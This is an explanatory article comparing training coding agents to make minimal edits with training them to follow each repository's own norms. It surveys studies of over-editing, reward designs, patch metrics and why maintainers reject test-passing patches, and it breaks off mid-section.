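# Training coding agents to make small edits versus training them to follow each repository's norms

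## What a coding agent is expected to change, and the two things it can be trained toward

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits them and runs commands in a codebase to complete a task. *The End of Code Review* (2026) describes this as a loop in which the model calls a tool, such as a file editor or a test runner, reads the result and repeats until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. Examples include OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub Copilot. When working on existing software, the agent has to decide how to make the requested change, how much of the code to edit and which of the project's conventions to follow.

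Developers can train coding agents to keep every edit small, conventional and conservative, whatever the project, or to find out each project's requirements for changes and follow them.

### One small bug fix

*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) gives the example of a function, `parse_date`, that turns text into a date. When the text is empty, the function stops with an error, and someone reports that it should return `None`, which means "no value" in Python. A developer fixes the bug by adding two lines to the program's repository, which consists of its files and their change history. These line changes are called a patch. Because the project accepted this patch, it also serves as the reference patch, against which other attempts at the fix are compared.

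Suppose an agent takes on the same task and writes a patch with four separate changes: the fix, a guard that checks the input's type, a new name for a local variable, and a line that logs a debugging message. The agent submits the patch as a pull request, which the project's maintainers review and may merge. The task's test checks that `parse_date("")` returns `None`. Removing the fix makes the test fail, but removing any one of the other three changes does not, so the agent has over-edited, meaning that it has changed more than the task requires.

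Agents can also make the opposite mistake and leave out changes that a repository requires. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a case from Jinja, a Python library for filling in text templates. Jinja's contribution guide requires every code change to include a changelog entry. An agent running on the model Qwen 3.5 Flash added an option to one of Jinja's filters (functions that transform a value inside a template), wrote tests, updated the documentation inside the code and passed all 171 functional checks. But it did not add a changelog entry, which the task description had not mentioned.

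Both patches count as successes in the resolve rate, which is the share of tasks whose final patch passes the tests. A maintainer could still reasonably send either one back. In one study that Goel and colleagues cite, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed.

### How training shapes an agent's edits

Supervised fine-tuning gives a model worked examples and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make it more likely to answer in the same way. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) trained a model this way on broken functions paired with their smallest repairs, which they knew because they had planted the bugs themselves.

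Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same task, one better and one worse, and shifts the model toward the better one. Zhu and colleagues had the model write eight candidate repairs for each bug, discarded those that failed the tests, and used the smallest remaining edit as the preferred answer and the largest as the rejected one. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate small model that only trims patches written by other systems. This model first learned from bloated patches matched with concise ones, then from DPO pairs in which the developer's own patch was preferred and a longer attempt by the model was rejected.

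Reinforcement learning can train an agent without giving it an answer to copy. The agent attempts a task several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The standard score for coding agents is all or nothing. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as 1 if a patch passes every hidden test and 0 if it fails any. Some of these are fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the original code and should pass once the requested change is made. The rest, usually the large majority, are pass-to-pass tests, which already pass and check that the patch hasn't broken existing behavior. For `parse_date`, the empty-text test is fail-to-pass, while a test that an ordinary date is still parsed correctly would be pass-to-pass.

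If *oₜ* is 1 when test *t* passes and 0 when it fails, the reward for a task with *m* tests is simply

R = o₁ × o₂ × … × oₘ.

This reward depends only on a patch's test results, so two patches with the same results earn the same reward, however different they are otherwise. The two-line repair of `parse_date` and the four-part patch both earn 1, and so does the Jinja patch with or without its changelog entry. In a more extreme example from Zhu and colleagues, one line was enough to repair a planted bug, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input checks and data-cleaning steps, and passed the same five tests. Pass-to-pass tests penalize an unneeded edit only if it breaks something they cover. Other unneeded edits do not lower the reward, so a short patch earns no more than a long one. When Zhu and colleagues trained a model on correctness alone, it produced working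 but bulky edits.

More tests would narrow this gap but probably wouldn't close it. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) points out that the intent behind a change may depend on offline discussions, past project conventions or maintainers' expectations, and that the task description often leaves some of this out. Agents can also be scored in other ways. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, sorts scores into those from running the code, those for similarity to a reference answer and those from a learned model of people's preferences. It finds that existing approaches typically capture only part of what developers want. Anyone who wants better patches therefore has to use something in addition to tests, but people disagree about what that should be.

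### One habit for every project, or each project's own rules

A small-edit preference is a trained tendency to change as little as the task needs, whether the repository is a template library or a bank's payment system. A trainer can reward it without knowing the project's customs, using only the patch and some measure of how much of it is unnecessary.

Norm-following requires different changes in different repositories. The right patch for the same bug may be two lines in one repository and, in another, two lines plus a test, a documentation update and a changelog entry. A repository norm, as He and colleagues define it, is a requirement, a recommendation or a code convention with evidence behind it. It comes with the files it governs, the condition that triggers it and any exceptions. Their example is "For new tests, use pytest" (pytest is a common testing tool). The rule is to use pytest,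 the files are those in the test folder, and the condition is that someone is adding a new test. An agent that also converted all the old tests would be going beyond the norm.

The general habit is to make edits that are small, conventional, and conservative. A small edit changes little code, a conventional one is written the way most programmers would write it, and a conservative one leaves existing behavior alone. A patch often has all three properties, but not always.

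An edit can be small without being conservative, meaning that it preserves existing behavior. For example, a very short fix for `parse_date` would catch every error of the type that empty text raises and return `None` instead. The test would pass. But if the function had used the same error type to reject nonsense dates, it would now return those dates as missing values, and any code that relied on the error would keep running without it. The agent's renamed variable is the opposite case, because it makes the patch bigger without changing any behavior.

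Code written in a conventional style can break a repository's own rules. In ordinary Python, asking for the smallest item of an empty list raises an error, and most programmers would let it. Jinja's filters that pick one element from a sequence (`first`, `last`, `random`, `min` and `max`) return a configurable "undefined" value instead. Someone who added another such filter in everyday Python style would violate that norm, and their patch would probably be shorter because it would lack the code that handles the empty case.

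Copying neighboring code is not safe either. Given an empty sequence, Jinja's `sum` returns its starting value, normally zero, and `join` returns an empty string. He and colleagues treat these two as counterexamples that limit the scope of the "undefined" norm. An agent that changed them to match the other five would be following the file's prevailing pattern, which is conventional in a sense, but the edit would not be at all conservative because it would change what existing templates produce.

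Goel and colleagues count a patch as small if removing any single block of it makes a test fail. This can be checked, though larger groups of blocks might still be removable together. Two stricter definitions are harder to apply. One is the patch with the fewest separate changes among all those that would pass, but Goel and colleagues note that searching for it is infeasible at the scale of a repository. The other is the smallest change in behavior that satisfies a specification, but projects rarely have a specification.

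### Where a repository's norms can live

A model trained to prefer small edits carries that preference from one repository to another. To follow a repository's norms, the agent also needs some way to learn what they are, and how it learns them affects what an experiment can show.

A repository's norms can be trained into the model's weights. *SERA* (2026) does this with open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. A team generates training data from its own repository and fine-tunes the model on it, so that the model learns the project's patterns and conventions and no longer needs them in its context. The team must repeat this as the codebase changes, and what the model learns about one project's conventions may not help with another.

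A repository's norms can be stored in a memory that the agent builds from past changes. In *Learning to Commit* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the agent attempts an old task without seeing the solution, then sees the change that the project's experts accepted. It records what it got wrong in a running document of naming habits, internal helper functions, boundaries between modules and maintainers' preferences. The agent reads this document before later tasks, and its weights do not change. Li and colleagues argue that maintainers reject working code because it ignores such norms, often by rebuilding a helper that the project already has, and that the current files alone do not show how the project tends to change. *Improving Code Localization with Repository Memory* (2025) describes a simpler memory, which stores recent changes with their messages and linked issues and which the agent can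 search by keyword. This memory is meant to help the agent find the right code, and any norms it conveys are incidental.

Norms can also be written in files that the agent receives. Many projects now include an instruction file with a name such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md; *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) cites a count of over 60,000 public GitHub repositories. According to *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026), these files contain coding conventions, project structure and testing instructions, among other things. Agents load them in different ways. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven agents, found that Codex joins the files in order from the top of the project down to the current folder, while Mistral Vibe and OpenCode load a subfolder's file only when the agent reads something inside that subfolder. People write most of these files by hand, but RepoNorm, a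 system by He and colleagues, generates them. It extracts candidate norms from guides, settings and source code, checks each against the repository, and gives the agent a set of pages sorted by the folders they apply to.

The remaining possibility is to train the agent to look for a repository's rules instead of storing any project's rules in its weights. In principle, this would work in a repository the agent has never seen. The closest examples train related skills. *CodeScout* (Sutawika, Soni and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to teach an agent with an ordinary Unix terminal to find the files, classes and functions relevant to a task. *SWE-QA-Pro* (2026) describes training a model to explore repositories and answer questions about them, with 1,000 questions for supervised fine-tuning and 464 for reinforcement learning against reference answers. These projects show that search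 can be trained, but neither rewarded an agent for finding a contribution rule and then obeying it.

Fine-tuning changes the model, whereas a memory document or an instruction file changes only what the agent reads. If one experiment trains a model to prefer small edits and another gives an unmodified model a folder of norms, a difference between their results is not evidence about which target is better, because the experiments also differ in method.

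### Four yardsticks

Patch size is the number of lines a patch adds and removes, usually compared with the number in the reference patch. It is easy to compute but doesn't depend on what the lines contain, so sixty lines of new tests count the same as sixty lines of rewritten logic.

Excess edit distance is a finer measure. Zhu and colleagues count the tokens (names, operators, punctuation) that must change to turn the buggy function into the model's version, then divide by the number of tokens in the longer of the two. They calculate the same fraction for the known smallest fix and subtract it from the model's. Zero means the model changed no more than that fix did. The measure needs a known smallest fix, so it works better for bugs that researchers have planted than for new features, for which many different patches might be right.

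Necessity precision, from Goel and colleagues, scores a patch without comparing it to an ideal one. They split the patch into blocks of adjacent changed lines, undo one block at a time and rerun the tests. The score is the share of blocks whose removal makes a test fail, so the four-part `parse_date` patch gets one quarter. Because undoing a changelog entry makes no test fail, the entry counts as unneeded even where the project requires it. Goel and colleagues avoid this distortion by reporting code blocks separately from tests and documentation, but a code block that matters only for an untested input still counts as unneeded.

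Norm compliance rate is the share of a project's applicable norms that a patch satisfies, averaged over tasks. He and colleagues count only the norms that their automated checks can decide. If the Jinja patch had faced four norms (tests, documentation, a version note and a changelog entry), it would have scored three quarters because it lacked the changelog entry. Padding doesn't lower the score unless a norm forbids it. If the agent had added the changelog entry along with fifty lines of needless input checks, the patch would have scored 1 on the same four norms.

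## The case for a general preference for small edits

Four claims support training agents to prefer small edits: working code contains decisions the agent cannot see, reviewers have to read every changed line, tests miss some of the damage a change does, and a small edit limits that damage even when the agent knows nothing about the project. Zhu and colleagues make most of these claims about brownfield work (changing an existing program instead of writing a new one). They mostly assert the claims, but their results and those of three similar projects give each some support.

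### Why leave working code alone

Code often contains distinctions that a rewrite can lose. *QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a function that should round to the nearest integer, with halves going away from zero, so that 14.5 becomes 15 and −14.5 becomes −15. The broken version had separate branches for positive and negative halves and rounded the wrong way in both. A model trained only to pass tests replaced the function with a shorter one that treated all halves alike and still turned −14.5 into −14. A model trained to make small edits swapped the two rounding calls and kept everything else. The two branches were evidence of what the function's author intended, and only the second model's repair used that evidence.

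Extra changes also take up a reviewer's time, because someone has to work out what each one does and whether it is safe. *PAFT* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs. A loop over command-line options was supposed to skip any option without an affirmative value, but it used `break`, which ends the loop, instead of `continue`, which moves on to the next option. A model with ordinary fine-tuning made the one-word fix and passed the tests, but it also added a check for missing or empty text. A reviewer would then have to read another branch with no clear connection to the bug.

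Programmers seem to prefer smaller patches. Zhu and colleagues showed three experienced developers 100 pairs of working repairs, without saying which model wrote which, and asked which repair was easier to review and which was more faithful to the original code. The majority chose the repair with the lower excess edit distance in 94.8% of decided cases for ease of review and 96.9% for faithfulness. Yang and colleagues ran a similar comparison with three computer science PhDs, whose preferences also agreed well with edit distance. However, the researchers had told these judges to prefer patches without unnecessary changes, so some of that agreement comes from the instructions. When the researchers' measures conflicted, character-level edit distance still matched the judges' preferences well, while counts of changed lines did little better than chance. Both studies recorded only preferences,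 so they don't show whether smaller patches are faster to review or whether reviewers catch more mistakes in them.

Tests can miss the damage done by an unnecessary change. In one of Zhu and colleagues' tasks, a function logged processor readings with one record per line. GPT-5.5 fixed the planted bugs but also changed the function to collect all the readings and write them as a single list at the end. The tests passed, but any other program that read the log line by line would have stopped working.

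Finally, a small edit is less likely to break something the agent doesn't understand, because a line that nobody edits usually keeps doing what it did before. There are exceptions, such as the very short `parse_date` fix that hides other errors. But an agent can follow a policy of preferring small edits even in a repository it has never worked in before.

### How far models go beyond the smallest fix

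To get tasks with a known smallest fix, Zhu and colleagues took 400 Python functions from BigCodeBench, a set of programming problems with reference solutions and tests, and damaged each in one or two places. They might change `<` to `<=`, make a loop run one step too far, or reverse a sort. They kept a damaged function only if it failed its tests. The functions average about ten lines and 110 tokens. Half of the fixes change a single token, and none touches more than two lines.

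In symbols, if *C* is the damaged function, *G* the original, *M* the model's repair and *d* the length-adjusted token distance between two versions, excess edit distance is

E = d(M, C) − d(G, C).

If a 100-token function has one wrong token, the exact fix has a distance of 1/100. A repair that corrects the token and adds 60 tokens of input checks is 160 tokens long and differs from the damaged version by 61 tokens, so its distance is 61/160, or about 0.38. Its excess over the exact fix is therefore about 0.37.

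By this measure, models with similar success rates edit very differently. Claude Opus 4.7 without extended reasoning passed the tests on 91.8% of tasks with an average excess of 0.07. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort passed on 82.3% with an average excess of 0.30. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.33 without high reasoning effort and 0.39 with it. Zhu and colleagues gave 20 models five attempts each at the one-line bug to which GPT-5.4 added 60 lines. Among the models that passed every time, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60, so the longer patches were clearly unnecessary.

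Hard bugs were not the main cause of over-editing either. Among the bug types that caused the most over-editing, errors in slice bounds, where the code takes one element too many or too few from a list, had both the highest pass rate (87.4%) and the largest average excess (0.35). Bigger models did not reliably make smaller edits. In one family of open-weight models, average excess rose from 0.108 in the 14-billion-parameter version to 0.127 in the 32-billion-parameter version. Extra reasoning helped some models and made others worse. It would be risky to assume that over-editing will disappear as models improve.

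To find out what the extra code was for, Zhu and colleagues examined 530 working repairs by five models, each with an excess of at least 0.5. These are extreme cases, about 6% of all the working repairs. GPT-5.5 labeled them, and a repair could have several labels. Of the 530, 64.2% had defensive checks, such as validation or fallbacks for inputs that the task never mentioned. In 63.2%, the model had rewritten the flow of data through the function, essentially solving the problem from scratch. Another 34.7% changed the function's outputs or side effects, as in the logging example, and 23.6% added features such as extra plots. GPT-5.5 had written about 40% of the repairs it labeled. Without those, the share with defensive checks drops to 53.0%, and the share with data-flow rewrites rises to 69.7%. The label for changed outputs is the least reliable, since five models that applied the same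 categories to a sample agreed on it only moderately.

A large excess doesn't always mean that the model made unnecessary edits. A person who checked 100 of the high-excess repairs found that 79 contained needless edits and 17 were valid alternatives to the reference fix, and could not decide about the other four.

### What one added sentence can do

Models over-edit less when told to preserve the original code. Zhu and colleagues' ordinary request ended with "Fix and complete my function." A second version added "but keep as much of the original code as possible." Across 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting, this addition cut the average excess edit distance from 0.195 to 0.131 and raised the average pass rate from 81.5% to 83.7%. The pass rate rose in 40 of the 50 combinations. The repairs also added about a quarter less cognitive complexity, a measure of how hard code is to follow,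 which rises with branches and nesting.

The higher pass rate suggests that rewriting working code was causing some of the failures. But the benchmark favors that result, because a model gains by keeping code that is known to be right, and everything in the damaged function except the planted bug is. Real code that needs a repair may have other faults.

Training may still be worth the trouble, because the one-sentence instruction left a good deal of excess behind. It cut the excess of GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort from 0.30 to 0.16, still more than twice that of Opus 4.7 without the instruction. The wording also mattered. When Zhu and colleagues tried other instructions on the open-weight model Qwen3-14B, asking for the smallest possible patch cut excess from 0.123 to 0.035, compared with 0.074 for the original sentence. A three-line limit cut it further, to 0.024, but lowered the pass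 rate by about a point compared with the original sentence.

In other experiments, prompts were less dependable. When Yang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B for minimal changes on Defects4J, its average edit grew slightly, from 142.9 to 148.6 characters, although it fixed more bugs. Ke and colleagues made a similar request to GPT-4 for repairs in Verilog, a language for describing hardware. The share of attempts that worked and were no larger than the reference fix rose from 2.3% to 22.1%, but the overall pass rate fell from 69.5% to 56.0%. Small or older models may be worse at keeping edits small while they solve a problem. Whatever the reason, a trainer who wants a model to make small edits reliably has a reason to train it to do so.

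### Putting a price on extra edits

Zhu and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. It made 16 attempts at each of about 4,100 damaged functions, and each attempt received a reward:

r = 0.1 − E if the repair passes the tests, and r = −0.2 if it fails.

A working repair scores 0.1 − E, where E is the excess, and a broken one scores −0.2. The scores are equal at E = 0.3, and above that a working repair scores lower than a broken one. The table applies the formula to the 100-token function with one wrong token.

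| Attempt | Excess (E) | Reward |
|---|---:|---:|
| Exact fix | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Fix plus 10 extra tokens | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Fix plus 44 extra tokens | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| Fix plus 60 extra tokens | 0.37 | −0.27 |
| Failed repair | any | −0.20 |

A line in these functions has about eleven tokens, so four lines of needless checks are enough to make a correct repair score no higher than a failed one. GPT-5.4's average repair would score even lower. Training compares each attempt with the average for its group of 16, so when most repairs in a group are small, the model becomes less likely to produce a large one, even if it works.

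The argument for ranking working code below broken code is that tests catch a failed repair, whereas a bloated repair that passes goes on to a reviewer with its extra changes hidden among the necessary ones. This is defensible when every task has a tiny fix, as every task here did by design, but less so for the one in six high-excess repairs that were valid alternatives, which this formula would also score below a failure.

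Zhu and colleagues then changed parts of the reward and tested each version on kinds of bugs that were absent from training.

| What the reward covers | Pass rate | Excess | Added complexity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correctness only | 73.5% | 0.189 | 0.677 |
| Edit size only | 77.5% | 0.070 | 0.284 |
| Edit size and cognitive complexity | 77.0% | 0.151 | 0.769 |
| Correctness and edit size | 78.2% | 0.050 | 0.185 |

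Rewarding edit size as well as correctness cut excess editing by almost three quarters and gave a higher pass rate than rewarding correctness alone. Rewarding edit size alone also did well, but Zhu and colleagues attribute this largely to how they built the data, in which a correct solution is also a minimal one. Outside such a benchmark, a tiny patch can be wrong, so this result is weaker evidence than it appears. Adding cognitive complexity to the reward worsened the results, even on complexity itself, probably because the score is too coarse to guide one-token repairs.

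The same study tested how much of the model has to change. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a model's original weights and trains a small add-on, whose capacity is set by its rank. At rank 1, the model still over-edited, with an excess of 0.166. Its pass rate had stopped improving by rank 16, but excess kept falling, from 0.087 at rank 16 to 0.051 at rank 64. Training all the weights gave nearly the same excess, 0.050. The model's score on a separate test of general coding ability hardly changed.

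Zhu and colleagues conclude that minimal editing is mostly a preference and not a new skill. The effect of the added sentence supports this, since a model couldn't produce smaller repairs on request unless it already knew how. A version of the experiment with exactly one bug per function also supports it, because reinforcement learning cut excess from 0.089 to 0.024 while the pass rate only rose from 74.5% to 75.3%. The LoRA result wouldn't settle the matter alone, since a small adapter can teach skills as well as preferences. If Zhu and colleagues are right, a developer could add the habit with little compute and without making the model worse at other work.

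### Other ways to train the habit

When Ke and colleagues trained models on correctness alone, pass rates rose and so did the amount of rewriting, until the number of edited lines exceeded 60% of the length of the original program. Their alternative reward is milder than Zhu and colleagues'. A failed repair earns 0 and a passing one earns 1, minus a penalty for being larger than the other passing attempts at the same bug. The penalty is at most 0.05, so a large repair that passes always earns more than one that fails. It applies only if at least 80% of the attempts pass (at least seven out of eight, for example).

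Even a penalty of 0.05 can affect training strongly, because the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. When all eight attempts pass, their rewards differ only because of size, and the division turns gaps of two or three hundredths into a full-strength signal. When one attempt fails, its reward of zero accounts for most of the variation, and size has little effect. In effect, training favors correctness until the model can solve a bug reliably, and then favors shorter solutions. The 80% threshold seems to matter less than the size of the penalty. Removing the threshold made almost no difference on Python, whereas raising the maximum penalty to 0.25 lowered the pass rate from 91.2% to 88.8%.

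On Verilog, correctness-only training raised the pass rate of a 7-billion-parameter model from 57.4% to 68.4%, but the share of attempts that worked and were no larger than the reference fix fell from 36.7% to 8.5%. With the edit penalty, the pass rate was 68.7% and the share of small working repairs was 68.1%, so nearly every working repair was no larger than the reference fix. These results are probably better than they would be on other bugs, because the Verilog test and training bugs came from the same collection of programs and were all planted by models. On Python bugs planted by people, the share of small working repairs rose from 60.7% to 81.6%. After training, a 3-billion-parameter model produced less varied repairs and solved 81.1% of the Python bugs when given ten tries at each, down from 86.5%.

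Small edits can also make a model faster. Some systems guess that the next stretch of output will match the existing code and have the model check several tokens at once. The guess is right more often when the model changes less. Ke and colleagues measured up to 15% more tokens per second after training with the edit penalty, while training for correctness alone slowed the model by up to 35%.

Yang and colleagues' method, PAFT (preservation-aware fine-tuning), uses no rewards and runs no tests during training. It starts from pairs of broken and fixed programs and marks every token in the fixed version that also appears in a matching stretch of the broken one. Ordinary fine-tuning penalizes the model equally for every token of the answer that it predicts badly. PAFT doubles the penalty on the copied tokens:

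L = Σ wₜℓₜ / Σ wₜ,

where *ℓₜ* is the penalty for token *t*, and *wₜ* is 2 for a copied token and 1 for any other. Two further changes complete the recipe. The model also learns to predict the prompt, which includes the broken code, and it sees the pairs in order from the smallest fix to the largest.

With only 1,535 pairs, mostly from programming exercises, PAFT raised DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's success rate on Defects4J to 10.1%, from 5.8% for the untrained model and 6.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. The average edit fell from 142.9 characters to 93.5 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 80.7 with PAFT. Those averages cover only the bugs that each version fixed, so they don't compare exactly the same tasks. The double weight seems to matter, since the rest of the recipe without it gave a success rate of 8.3% and an average edit of 111.2 characters. Quadrupling the weight also gave worse results,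 with a success rate of 8.2% and an average edit of 106.9 characters. Yang and colleagues think too much emphasis on copying leaves the model with too little practice at making the repair.

In *CROCODIL*, Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) had five models write their own versions of functions from real Rust projects and then apply the developers' later changes to every version. The four open-weight models tended to edit their own code less than code by other models. The difference appeared in 14 of 16 comparisons, though it was statistically significant in only seven. Models may therefore over-edit partly because they rewrite unfamiliar code in their own style. If so, this is a particular problem for agents working in existing repositories, where most of the code is someone else's.

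Their reward multiplies a score for similarity by a score for working code:

R = 1 / (1 + 0.33 × Dₘ/Dₕ) × (0.2b + 0.4p₁ + 0.4p₂).

*Dₘ* and *Dₕ* are the sizes of the model's edit and the developer's edit, each calculated by multiplying the number of changed characters plus one by the number of changed lines plus one. In the second part, *b* is 1 if the code compiles, *p₁* is the share of previously passing tests that still pass, and *p₂* is the share of previously failing tests that now pass. A perfect edit of the developer's size earns 1/1.33, or about 0.75.

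Because the reward multiplies the similarity score by the working-code score, a correct edit that is larger than the developer's can earn slightly less than no edit. If the model returns the damaged function unchanged, and it still compiles and passes its old tests, the similarity score is close to 1 and the working-code score is 0.6, so the model earns about 0.6. If the developer changed 100 characters on four lines, and the model writes a fully correct edit that changes 150 characters on six, its *D* is 2.1 times the developer's and it earns 0.59. Under Zhu and colleagues' reward, returning the damaged function always counts as a failure.

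Zhong and colleagues trained Olmo3 7B, which over-edited the most of their five models, with this reward. Afterward its average edit was roughly half as large, and it passed all the tests more often on code written by each of the other four models. On functions written by Qwen3.5, for example, the average edit shrank from 413 characters to 233, and the share passing every test rose from 16.9% to 19.1%. Some of the shrinkage came from attempts that failed or made no edit. On tasks the model solved both before and after training, the average edit shrank only from 93 characters to 74.

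The trained model also returned about a fifth of the functions unchanged. Most of those didn't compile, presumably because the rest of the developers' change had already altered the code around them, so leaving them unchanged would seldom have earned the full 0.6. But training had made the model more likely to leave a task undone. It was especially poor at replacing a name throughout a function. In one task, it kept the error type `LexError` instead of changing it to `Reject`, a simple substitution that the untrained model made correctly.

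### Do results from single functions count?

Most of this evidence comes from repairs to single short functions, which differs greatly from a coding agent's work. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this and exclude refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does) and new features, because those tasks may call for a broad rewrite. Ke and colleagues also worked on single functions. Yang and colleagues used bugs from full Java projects but gave the model the one file that needed fixing.

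Zhong and colleagues' tasks come closest to ordinary development. They are changes that developers made to functions of 20 to 200 lines, and they include new behavior as well as repairs. The researchers expect the method to carry over to larger changes, since a change to many files consists of many changes to functions, but they did not test this. Their prompts also included the rest of the developers' patch, whereas an agent working on a whole repository has to decide for itself which functions to change. The failure with `LexError` suggests that this could go wrong, because a renamed type may have to change in dozens of files.

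The models in all four projects wrote out the repaired code in one answer. None was trained as an agent that could search a codebase, run commands and revise its work. A model that has to produce the whole function anyway can easily rewrite a line that didn't need to change. Ke and colleagues point out that in larger codebases models usually write patches, which they see as a natural fit for their method. But patches may also contain fewer unnecessary changes to remove.

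A defender of small edits can reply that the reasons for the preference are stronger in a large project, which has more hidden decisions and more code for a reviewer to worry about. That seems right, but the trainer still has to decide how large an edit should be. Zhu and colleagues know the answer because they planted the bugs, and Zhong and colleagues take it from the developer's patch. Ke and colleagues' reward only compares working attempts with one another, so it needs no reference and would be the easiest to use on new tasks. But if every attempt at a task in Jinja passed the tests and only some included the required changelog entry, a size penalty on the whole patch would penalize those attempts for including it.

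## The case for teaching agents each repository's norms

People who favor repository norms point to patches like the one for Jinja, which passed every test but lacked a changelog entry. They argue that if a patch breaks the project's rules, someone has to send it back or finish it, however small it is. They also say that projects reject working code that ignores their helper functions, structure or contribution rules, and that no general habit can cover those rules because they differ between projects.

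### Why maintainers turn down working code

Li and colleagues compare a coding agent to an outside contractor who has never read the project. An engineer who joins a mature project first reads old changes and learns which internal functions everyone uses and what the maintainers prefer. An agent skips this and produces what Li and colleagues call "alien code", which often works but doesn't resemble the code around it. It also tends to be long, partly because the agent writes new versions of helper functions that the project already has. On this view, some over-editing comes from ignorance of the project, and an agent that knew the repository would write less even if it weren't rewarded for brevity.

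METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, tested whether maintainers would accept AI-written patches that pass SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark uses tests to score fixes for 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) concludes that maintainers would refuse roughly half of the passing patches, even after adjusting for noise in their decisions. METR does not treat this result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do, because the agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to respond to feedback. The overall rate also does not separate refusals over broken norms from refusals over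 bugs that the tests missed.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, measured compliance directly. They used a language model to collect design constraints, which are a project's limits on how a programmer may solve a problem, from maintainers' comments on old pull requests. A constraint might require certain methods to pass errors up to their callers instead of catching them. They linked 1,787 constraints to 495 issues in six repositories and had a language model judge whether agents' patches satisfied them. On issues from SWE-bench Verified, the agents passed the tests 70% to 76% of the time. But across the whole benchmark, fewer than half of the patches that resolved an issue satisfied every constraint. Passing the tests was only weakly associated with compliance, with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, never exceeding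 0.11.

Yu and colleagues describe a case from Django, a framework for building websites. Some database queries returned duplicate results, and a developer fixed this by adding a call to `distinct()`, which removes duplicates. The tests passed and the project accepted the patch, but developers later reverted it because it did not work properly with PostgreSQL, a common database. The issue stayed open for nearly ten years, until reviewers compared three solutions and chose `Exists()` instead. When Yu and colleagues gave the issue to an agent running on Gemini 3 Pro, it added `distinct()` and passed all the benchmark's tests. The agent's mistake was a bug that the tests missed rather than a breach of convention. But the project had already tried this short, obvious repair, and an agent that knew the project's history could have avoided repeating the mistake.

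Studies of rejected pull requests give this argument less support. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) sorted 600 rejected pull requests by agents and found that problems with the code accounted for only 22%. Another 31% failed for reasons to do with the pull request as a whole, such as duplicating someone else's work or adding a feature nobody wanted. Some broke a project rule unrelated to code, the requirement to sign a contributor license agreement. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 306 rejected fixes and found that the most common reasons concerned relevance. In 17.3% of cases the pull request had been inactive for a long time, and in 5.9% another one had superseded it. Maintainers may sometimes ignore a pull request because its code looks unlike the rest of the project, but these counts don't show whether that happens. Li and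 colleagues call poor fit with the project the root cause of rejection, which seems too strong.

### Why a general habit can't supply the rules

One project may require contributors to write changelog entries by hand, while another forbids it because a script generates the changelog. An agent that does the same thing in both will break a rule in one. If a share *p* of its projects require the entry and the rest forbid it, such an agent can comply in at most the larger of *p* and 1 − *p* of them. To do better, it has to find out which kind of project it is working on. Training it to write shorter or more conventional code won't help, because it still won't know which rule the project follows.

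Agents often don't look up a repository's norms in its contribution guide, even though a capable agent could. In an experiment by He and colleagues, three models had access to the whole repository but no added guidance, and on average they satisfied only 25% to 34% of the norms on tests, documentation, changelogs and similar matters.

Some norms are also hard to find in the current files. Yu and colleagues found that the reasons behind a project's design were often in old review discussions, where one comment might mix several concerns or one constraint might be spread over several pull requests. An agent that reads only the current code would have to guess at those reasons.

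### Learning from a project's past changes

Li and colleagues propose a method for recovering some of this knowledge from commits, the recorded changes in a project's history. The method goes through commits in date order, and for each one, a language model writes a task description that gives the purpose of the change but leaves out file names, function names and the solution.

The agent writes a patch using this description, the code from before the change, and its running notes, called the skill document. It sees the accepted change only after writing the patch. It may have edited the wrong files, solved the problem with different logic, missed an internal function or written in a different style. Finally, it updates the skill document by adding new lessons, correcting those that were partly right and retiring any that the accepted change contradicts.

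If *Mₜ₋₁* is the document before task *t*, *dₜ* the description, *Pₜ* the agent's patch and *Aₜ* the accepted change, the update is

Mₜ = Update(Mₜ₋₁, Pₜ, Aₜ, dₜ).

Here "Update" means that the agent edits a document. Including the agent's own attempt, *Pₜ*, focuses the document on mistakes this agent makes, so it needn't cover what the agent would get right anyway. Including the accepted change gives the agent something reliable to learn from. In some earlier memory systems, agents reflected on their attempts without seeing a correct answer, and Li and colleagues argue that such agents can reinforce their own errors.

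The researchers tested the method on an internal repository of reinforcement learning software. They selected 386 commits with substantial changes from a total of 2,738, then sampled 24 for the agent to learn from and seven later ones for the test. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted the seven test tasks with and without a skill document.

They measured file overlap by dividing the number of files that both the agent and the developer changed by the number that either changed. If the developer edited files A and B and the agent edited B and C, the overlap is one third. They also calculated the excess lines in each patch:

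excess lines = (agent's lines − developer's lines) / developer's lines.

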